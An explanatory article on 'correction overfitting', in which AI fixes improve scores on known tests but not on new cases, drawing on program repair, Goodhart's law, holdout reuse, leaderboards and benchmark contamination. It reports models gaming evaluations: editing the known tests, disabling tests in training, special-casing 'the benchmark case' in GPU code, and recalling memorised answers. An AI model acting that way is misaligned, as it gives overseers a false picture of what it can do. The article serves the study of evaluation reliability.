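# Correction overfitting: when AI systems improve on known tests and graders but not on new cases

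## How a correction can fit the test and miss the problem

Much of the work of building an AI system is correcting it. An evaluator finds a fault, the developers change the system to remove it, and someone measures the system again. The evaluator may be a person, a program, another AI model or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Correction overfitting occurs when such a change improves results on the tests or graders that the developers used to make or choose it, but improves results on new cases much less, or not at all. For example, a chatbot might stop flattering users in the test conversations but keep flattering them everywhere else.

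"Correction overfitting" is not a standard term. The closest terms come from automated program repair, where software tools rewrite faulty code and run tests to check the result. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, use "patch overfitting" for patches that pass the given tests but are still wrong. Within AI, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, describe systems that improve on the metric for a requirement, such as fairness or robustness, but get worse at the requirement itself or at their main task. They examined 74 papers that measured such a requirement. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve the measurement, yet 59 of the 74 gave no recommendation on how developers should use feedback from these measurements.

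### The correction loop

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a guide for engineering teams, illustrates the start of the loop with an app that recognises cats. The team examines about 100 pictures that the app got wrong and counts the causes. Dogs account for 8% of the errors, lions and other great cats for 43%, and blurry images for 61% (one picture can have two causes). Fixing the dog problem can therefore remove at most 8% of the errors, so the team does better to start with another cause.

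Chatbot developers do much the same with conversations. When they find a fault, they often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. They may write good answers for the model to imitate. Or they may score the model's own answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings, so that training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Then they rerun the test that revealed the fault. If they have several versions, trained on different data or for different lengths of time, they keep the one with the best score.

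Each of these steps is reasonable. But the score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and they have used it to find the fault, guide the repair and judge the result. Proxies misled OpenAI when it updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The new version endorsed nearly anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. OpenAI wasn't trying to correct sycophancy in that update, so the case illustrates a bad proxy rather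 than an overfitted correction.

The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which developers don't use to train the system or to choose between versions. Ng suggests a partial form of this. Engineers take 5,000 test pictures and inspect the errors in a random 500, the "Eyeball" set. They never look at the other 4,500, the "Blackbox" set, but they may use its scores to choose between versions. If results improve much faster on the Eyeball set than on the Blackbox set, the team has overfitted the Eyeball set. But both sets come from the same pool, so a rule that works only for that pool will raise both scores. To catch such a rule, developers need novel cases, which differ from the known tests in content, setting or format but raise the same underlying concern.

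### A worked example

In an invented example, a chatbot gives in when users insist on something false. It does this on 40% of the 500 prompts in a test. The developers fine-tune it on similar conversations, and the rate falls to 4%. They then ask people who have never seen the test to write 500 new prompts in which a user is mistaken, and they run the old and new versions on those.

| Invented test | Gives in, before training | Gives in, after training | Gain |
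|---|---|---|---|
| 500 known prompts | 40% | 4% | 36 points |
| 500 prompts by new authors | 38% | 33% | 5 points |

The share of the gain that carried over is the gain on the new cases divided by the gain on the known test, which is 5/36, or about 14%.

Training changed the chatbot a great deal, but most of the change was limited to the known prompts. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that training had removed nine-tenths of the fault, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that it had hardly done anything, and might order more of the same. If the known rate had fallen only from 40% to 35%, the same second row would have meant that the whole gain carried over. The correction would then have been weak, and more training might well have been the right response.

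The calculation uses gains instead of raw scores because scores on two different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when a user's input is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, and that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended phrasing shifts measured safety by 5 to 20 points. A model could therefore score 4% on one test and 15% on another without any overfitting.

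A gain of 5 points on 500 prompts is also close to noise. Treating the before and after results as independent samples gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way, so the share that carried over could be anything from nothing to roughly 30%. Running both versions on the same prompts may narrow that margin, but accounting for variation between training runs may widen it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model several times, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the order of the examples. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 points on its 1,000-item benchmark. Noise of that size can't explain the gap between 36 points and 5, but it does make the exact figure of 14% unreliable.

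It also matters how much the new cases differ from the training cases. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers trained models on questions in which the user states a preference for a wrong answer. They then measured sycophancy in the same situation, using different questions that also came with a user's suggested answer. Sycophancy has other forms, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) criticises evaluations that study one form and generalise to the whole. The forms may be only loosely related. *PARROT* (2025) cites a benchmark with separate tests for behaviours such as taking sides and mirroring the user, where correlations between the tests fell below 0.3. A chatbot could therefore keep its full improvement on new prompts about factual errors and still praise a hopeless business plan.

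Researchers have measured both rows for computer code. In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed and Shinnar (2025) took 449 faults in Python projects. For each fault, one AI system wrote a repair and another wrote a test from the fault's description (the known test), while the projects' own tests stayed hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 repairs passed the known test, but 50 of those failed the hidden ones. For the other 220 faults, the researchers ran a correction loop, giving the model the failing test and letting it revise the code for up to 15 rounds. Another 22 repairs then passed the known test, but only seven of them passed the hidden tests (eight by another count in the paper). One of the seven had been correct all along, and two repairs that used to be correct now failed, so the net gain was four, or about 18% of the apparent gain. The model also edited the known test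 in four of the 22 cases, which inflates the apparent gain a little. The model is now old, and the numbers are small. Ahmed and Shinnar also found that, averaged over all 449 faults, repair with known tests still improved hidden results.

### Why the wrong fix can score as well as the right one

A test of 500 prompts only measures what a chatbot does on those prompts. Many rules that produce the same behavior there produce different behavior elsewhere. The invented chatbot could have reached the same 4% score in several ways. It could have learned to weigh the evidence the user offers. It could have learned never to change its first answer, which fails whenever the user is right. Or it could have learned to stand firm when it sees a phrase the test's writers often used, such as "I'm pretty sure that", which fails when a user words the claim differently.

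D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. If only that score guides the process, the choice among those models is arbitrary. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model, in which infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts show this growth rate but can't determine β and D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case, and under 5% in the second.

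The same thing happens with language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and in the order of the training examples. On the usual test, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on a type of case that the training data did not stress, such as recognizing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A developer who kept the copy with the top usual score would in effect have been choosing at random for these new cases. D'Amour and colleagues found much the same with 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, whose performance on British patients was only weakly associated with their performance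 on other patients (a rank correlation of 0.135).

In more recent models, behaviour that training does not target also varies with the random seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score after the same fine-tuning was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a simple network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to tell them apart by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced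 to guessing when the shapes moved. They also cite a pneumonia detection system that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It did surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations that call for different repairs. In the first, the test itself favours the wrong feature. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought cancerous, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. Developers then have to change the data or the test. In the second, called underspecification, a good version of the model exists that scores equally high, and developers only need a way to recognise it.

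### Overfitting, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In ordinary overfitting, a model learns its training examples too closely and gets unseen examples of the same kind wrong. A model that has learned a shortcut handles unseen examples of the same kind but fails on different ones. An overfitted correction can fail in either way, even without training. In Ahmed and Shinnar's experiment, the models stayed fixed throughout, and only the code they wrote became too narrow. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) compared two repair tools with novice programmers on 998 faulty student programs, using two independent sets of tests. The students overfitted too, although the grading system told them only how many tests they had passed, not what the tests were.

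Reward hacking means scoring through a loophole without doing the task. Ahmed and Shinnar cite a case in which models being trained to repair software disabled the tests instead. With an overfitted correction, the improvement on known cases can be real, as with the invented chatbot, which does hold its ground on 96% of the known prompts. The distinction isn't always clear. One model in Ahmed and Shinnar's experiment responded to a complaint about inconsistent quotation marks with three text replacements in a row, just enough to satisfy the known test. That could be called either reward hacking or an overfitted correction.

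Goodhart's law is broader than any of these because it covers every measure used as a target, whether in economics, education or AI. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a past statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it "for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", goes back to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

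Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the link between a goal and its proxy:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also chooses lucky noise. If the two vary equally and independently, with a normal distribution, a version that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better.
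- **Extremal.** Optimisation pushes the score into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when heavy training against a reward model first improves the answers and then spoils them.
- **Causal.** The intervention itself changes how the proxy and the goal hang together.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with other aims exploits the measure. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, gives the example of Volkswagen cars that cut their emissions only during laboratory tests.

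In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. If the developers of the invented chatbot cut the known rate from 4% to 1%, the new rate would stay at 33% under the weak law and rise under the strong law.

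An overfitted correction often most resembles the causal mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two school tests whose results correlate, partly because both reward a general skill at taking tests. Once a teacher drills that skill, a pupil's mark on one test is likely to become a poorer guide to their mark on the other. Before the invented chatbot was corrected, its figures were similar on the known prompts (40%) and the new ones (38%). Afterwards they were 4% and 33%, so its result on the known prompts was no longer a good guide to its result on the new ones.

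## Selecting versions by repeated use of the same test

Developers can overfit a test without training on any of its questions by building several versions of a system, running the test on each and keeping the one that scores highest.

Suppose a system answers half of all questions of some kind correctly. A team tries 150 corrections, and none of them works, so the true accuracy of every version is still 50%. The team's test has 200 questions, which gives each score a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 150 scores will on average be about 2.65 standard errors, or 9 points, above the true accuracy. The team keeps a version that scores 59% and believes its correction added 9 points. On 200 new questions, that version will score about 50%.

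In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the versions answer the same 200 questions, and versions of one system tend to fail on the same ones. An easy set of questions then raises all the scores together without giving the winner a lead. If the errors of any two versions have correlation r, the expected bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 halves it to just under 5 points. If all the versions gave identical answers, choosing between them would add no bias.

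The chosen version is no worse than the others, but its score is wrong. A team that believes it has fixed a fault will probably stop working on it.

### When earlier scores guide later attempts

In that example, the team could have built all 150 versions before running the test once. Developers more often look at the scores before deciding what to try next. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) distinguishes selection-based from adaptive overfitting, and the mathematics of the two differs a great deal.

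For k versions fixed in advance and a test of n questions, the probability that any score differs from that version's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For a fixed probability, ε scales as √(log k / n). With 200 questions and 150 versions, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 15 percentage points of the true accuracy. With 15,000 versions, the margin grows only to 18 points.

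If each attempt can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, as √(k / n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove this with an attack on a machine learning competition in which competitors submit lists of yes-or-no answers and receive a score. The attacker submits k lists of random answers, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each question. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, by on the order of 1/√n, and the vote combines these small advantages. On the 200-question test, 150 random lists would yield a final list that scores about 68%. The attacker knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on any other questions.

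The k replaces log k because k yes-or-no results can form up to 2^k different sequences, each of which could have led the developers to a different final version. The test has to be accurate for all of these versions, and the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this count to show that short answers from a test cause less overfitting than long ones.

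The same thing can happen to an honest analyst. For *The reusable holdout* (2015), the same researchers generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They put half the examples in a training set and half in a holdout set. Their simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that correlated best with the labels in the training set, dropped any whose correlations it could not confirm on the holdout set, and combined the rest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, which the analyst had already used to check the attributes.

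### Limiting what a test reveals

The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the developers and the holdout set. In the version they set out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, it works like this:

1. The developers submit a version of their system, and the algorithm computes its score on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a small random amount, the algorithm returns the training score. The developers learn only that the score held up.
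3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one unit from a budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. Here it prevents developers from learning much about any single test question. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported accuracies within about 4 points of the truth, although the researchers used smaller parameters than their proof requires.

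Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler. It stores a competitor's best score so far and publishes a new score, rounded, only if a submission beats the old one by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the competitor doesn't learn how close the new submission came. The error then grows at most as (log k / n)^(1/3), apart from a small term. In a second version, the margin depends on how much the new submission's results differ from the previous best's, question by question. On the 200-question test, a submission that differs from the current best on 40 questions would have to beat it by about 3 points.

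Blum and Hardt tried their random-answer attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The usual scoring method became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed about as large as the bias from picking the best-scoring of k random answer lists. So the Ladder removes most of the adaptive overfitting, but the ordinary selection bias remains. They also rescored the 1,785 submissions to a real competition, and the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the official ones.

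The protection weakens if one competitor holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Neither algorithm helps against shortcuts, which work just as well on new questions from the same pool.

### Measurements on ImageNet and Kaggle

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures that researchers had used for years to choose between image classifiers. They followed the original construction as closely as they could. Accuracy was 4% to 10% lower on the new test for a broad range of models, but newer models lost less than older ones. If years of selection had caused the fall, newer models should have lost more, because their developers had had more opportunity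 to adapt to the old test.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same group, extended the work to ImageNet, a much larger collection, and found the same pattern. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new tests, and each point gained on an old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. By the measure used in the previous section's worked example, more than 100% of the gain carried over, even though scores on the new tests were lower. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to tiny differences between the old and new pictures. Sensitivity to such differences is a weakness in the models, but a different one from adaptive overfitting.

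A new test set always differs a little from the old one, so it can't separate the two causes cleanly. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, allows a better experiment because it usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which supplies the scores competitors see, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions and found little or no adaptive overfitting.

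One of these competitions, in speech recognition, drew 24,263 submissions against a public part of 3,171 examples, so √(k / n) is greater than 1 and the worst-case theory allows any amount of overfitting. Yet the private scores of the top tenth of submissions were if anything slightly higher than their public ones. In another large competition, the top tenth's public scores were too high by only about one point. The few competitions with large gaps between public and private scores mostly had tiny test sets (one had 90 public examples) or a split that wasn't random. Roelofs and colleagues found more small discrepancies than chance should produce, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting may have occurred, but too little to matter much.

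Theory and measurement differ partly because the theory covers the worst case, and few competitors try to reconstruct the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Many competitors probably also use the same software libraries, so their errors are correlated and choosing the best score favors lucky entries less. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, and overfitting the public part of the test data doesn't improve a competitor's score on the private part.

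Roelofs and colleagues conclude that differences between the test data and later data may be a more pressing problem than reusing the test. This is convincing for large tests and human competitors, but less reassuring for a correction loop, where the test may have a few hundred prompts, the developers may see the result for each prompt, and automated alignment researchers can try far more corrections than people can.

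### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models by having users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions there in private and publish only the best result. For January to March 2025, the researchers counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

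The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names to measure the luck involved. (Many of them work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.) The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But a company that can hide the lower score benefits from the gap every time. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 21 points too high on average.

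Real variants also differ in quality. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that picks from a family of unequal variants, but they report inconsistent gains of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. Whichever is right, part of the gain is real in the sense that Arena users do prefer the chosen variant.

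That preference may not carry over to other tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data used to fine-tune a model from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Private testing also supplies more of this data, since every variant on the site collects users' prompts. The researchers' first recommendation was that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants.

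### Searching for faster GPU code

The clearest recent case of adaptive overfitting is in *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), for which Víctor Gallego had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up programs for graphics processors. Ten of the 22 tasks came from *Metal-Sci* (2026), his earlier benchmark of scientific computing, and twelve from cryptography. In each round, a model proposed a new version of the program. Software checked its answers, timed it on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes, and kept it if it beat the best version so far. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego timed the winner on a configuration that the search had not used.

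The search found a speed gain of at least 5% in 53 cases, and in 16 of them (30%) the gain did not carry over. These are four of the 16, with speeds as multiples of the starting program's:

| Task | Model | Measured configurations | Held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
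| Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| Wave simulation | Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

In the sumcheck task, a parameter d was 2 in every measured configuration and 3 in the held-out one. Opus added a fast code path for d = 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left the path for other values slow. This did not break the instruction against hardcoding such values, because the program read d at runtime and then chose a path. The Fourier program likewise had a fast path for a measured size and a very slow one for other sizes.

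The multiplication program contained no such branch, so someone reading the code for suspicious conditions would have found nothing. Opus had rewritten a subroutine so that it ran well when each thread used it three times, as in the measured configuration. In the held-out configuration, each thread used it 15 times, which exhausted the processor's fastest memory.

The 30% figure includes two harmless failures, one of them the wave simulation, in which the hardware was already close to its limit on the held-out configuration and no program could have run much faster. Excluding them leaves 14 cases of real overfitting, or 26%. The figure also leaves out four programs that passed the final check with code written for the held-out configuration, which three task descriptions had disclosed by mistake. When Gallego reran these three tasks without the disclosure, GPT-5.5's held-out speed on one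 of them fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

The size of the test explains much of why 15 rounds led to overfitting here when 24,000 submissions on Kaggle didn't. Gallego proves a version of the bound for adaptive choices and applies it to a search of ten rounds on three configurations. Even if the model learned only whether each attempt had won, the bound would allow an error larger than the whole range of possible scores. Keeping the error within a tenth of that range would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 with the detailed timings that the models received. A program can also check which configuration it is running on and behave accordingly, whereas a Kaggle competitor doesn't know which test examples are public.

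The models read the timings and sometimes named the benchmark when explaining their changes, so they were optimizing for the measured cases as well as being selected on them. Gallego therefore goes a little too far in attributing the result to selection pressure alone on the grounds that nobody asked the models to game the test. The study also used a single chip and ran each model once per task. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, the sumcheck program again ended up at 0.89 times its original speed on the held-out configuration, through a different special route, but the gain in multiplication didn't recur. Which shortcuts a search finds therefore depends on luck, and the exact failure rate is uncertain.

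### Selection across generations of models

Test scores also influence which models developers use as the basis for later ones. Eicher (2026) simulated this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using populations of very simple artificial models. Each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for its effect on an alignment test and one for its true value to the world. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the test score but has negative true value.

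The outcome depends mainly on the correlation ρ between a belief's test score and its true value. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when it is 0.8. When ρ was 0, selection raised the share to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that did badly on the test and kept the deceptive ones. When ρ was 1, the share was zero. The final test scores were around 0.4 in both cases, so nobody could have used them to tell the two populations apart, although the average true value was about 0 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

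In a variant with three groups of beliefs, 10% of the beliefs came from a deceptive group, and the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. The two figures measure different things, although Eicher finds the result troubling. The 32% includes any belief that fits the definition of deceptive, and some beliefs in the neutral group fit it from the start.

Eicher then let beliefs change at random between generations, as a stand-in for fine-tuning. Under the strongest selection, this raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection (−0.083 against −0.058), so the higher test score brought no real benefit.

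Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.06 when used alone. Gradually improving the correlation between the test and true value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4 percentage points. When Eicher combined both measures with random changes, the share fell by 9 points and true value rose by 0.12. Eicher didn't simulate the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't show how large the effect is in practice, because real models don't consist of independent beliefs with fixed values.

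## Training on a test's questions, near-copies and format

Developers can also overfit a model to a test by training on it, often without meaning to. Pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, uses text from across the internet, which may include the tests. When training data contains test questions or close equivalents, researchers call this contamination. A model can also gain an advantage without training on any of the questions, by training on similar tasks or on the test's answer format.

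### Exact copies

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained dozens of small language models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Models trained on up to about 10 copies solved almost none of the problems, as did models trained on no copies. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and the models trained on the most copies solved nearly all the problems.

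The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them, but not both. In both cases accuracy fell below 0.1%, so none of the gain carried over. However, the largest model had only 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and without the copies none of the models could do competition mathematics at all. A more capable model might have learned some method from the same solutions.

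Models also reproduced memorised solutions less reliably when their output was more random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few copies, but cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions, because they give the model more chances to depart from the memorised text.

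Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the correct solutions. They fitted it with the formula L = E + K·C^(−α), where C is the computation spent on pretraining and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Without copies of the test in the training data, E was 3.59. With a single copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.59. By this extrapolation, which rests on five small model sizes, one copy lowers loss more than unlimited computation would. Yet one copy hardly changed the number of problems solved, so loss can reveal exposure to the test even when the score has barely changed.

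A contaminated test can lead a developer to reject a real improvement. The researchers fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate practice problems, which is legitimate. This lowered the test loss in models that had seen the test fewer than 10 times, but raised it in models that had seen it more often. On the problems with changed numbers, however, the same fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 cases. The models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the memorised solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the test.

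### SWE-bench Verified

Much larger models memorise tests too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 faults from open-source Python projects. A model sees the code and a description of the fault and writes a repair, which hidden tests check. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the tests were unfair and that models had seen some of the answers.

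Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a repair to match details of the original one. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

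To check whether models had seen the test's problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced the new line of code and its position in the file. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

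The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only a name that the description omits, a model that remembers the name will outscore a better programmer that doesn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled an unmentioned parameter, `edit_only`, and the software version that introduced it. The flawed problems in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for progress that didn't depend on memory.

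OpenAI didn't estimate how many points memorisation had added, but *BenchChecker* (2026) gives a rough estimate. When it removed the problems it classed as contaminated, the scores of the ten leading submissions fell by up to 11.8% of their value. The fall was under 10% on problems that take a person less than an hour, and over 20% on those that take one to four hours. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, scores fell by up to 55.9%. The paper attributes the pattern to memorisation, although the remaining problems may also be harder for other reasons.

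OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models about that test, it found fewer and milder signs of exposure, and no model reproduced a complete repair. According to Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, as reported in *SWE Atlas* (2026), the company screened several versions of SWE-bench, including Pro, for signs of memorisation and left the suspect problems out of its headline scores.

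### Reworded equivalents

Developers usually try to remove test questions from training data by searching for long matching strings of words or characters. This search misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training example as equivalent to a test question if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if they differ in wording or programming language.

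Researchers searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model, using 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes. They used an embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each test question, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts and used a Gemini model to check up to 100 from each dataset for equivalence. They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set (competitive programming) and for all the problems in MBPP (short Python exercises). Olmo's reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed this.

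The researchers then ran filters that several AI companies have described, and some standard ones, on the equivalents they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents or 0.3% of the MBPP equivalents.

The figures of 76% and 100% are less serious than they sound, because 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs that the researchers classified, and 43% of the MBPP pairs, shared an algorithm but posed different problems. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a string, and the problem judged equivalent asks for the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Recognising that these have the same solution is part of what a programming test ought to measure. MBPP also asks for the volume of a sphere, which almost any large collection of code will contain. However, the search covered little of the pretraining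 text and the judge missed some equivalents, so the true number of equivalents is higher.

Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half to measure the effect on scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of the questions in one half, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Score before | Trained half, after | Other half, after | Related benchmark, before and after |
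|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | Equivalents | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Equivalents (reworded) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | Equivalents | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

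A developer who had held out half of MuSR would have concluded that the whole gain carried over. But the model did not improve on True Detective, another set of mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for improvement on new questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. All the MuSR stories have two suspects and come from one program that builds them around a logical structure, so a model can learn how these puzzles work without getting better at detective stories in general. In the MATH experiment, what the models learned from copies did not carry over even to reworded problems. But Olmo 3 is about 20 times larger than the largest of those models, could already solve two-thirds of the mysteries, and had a stronger model's reasoning to imitate.

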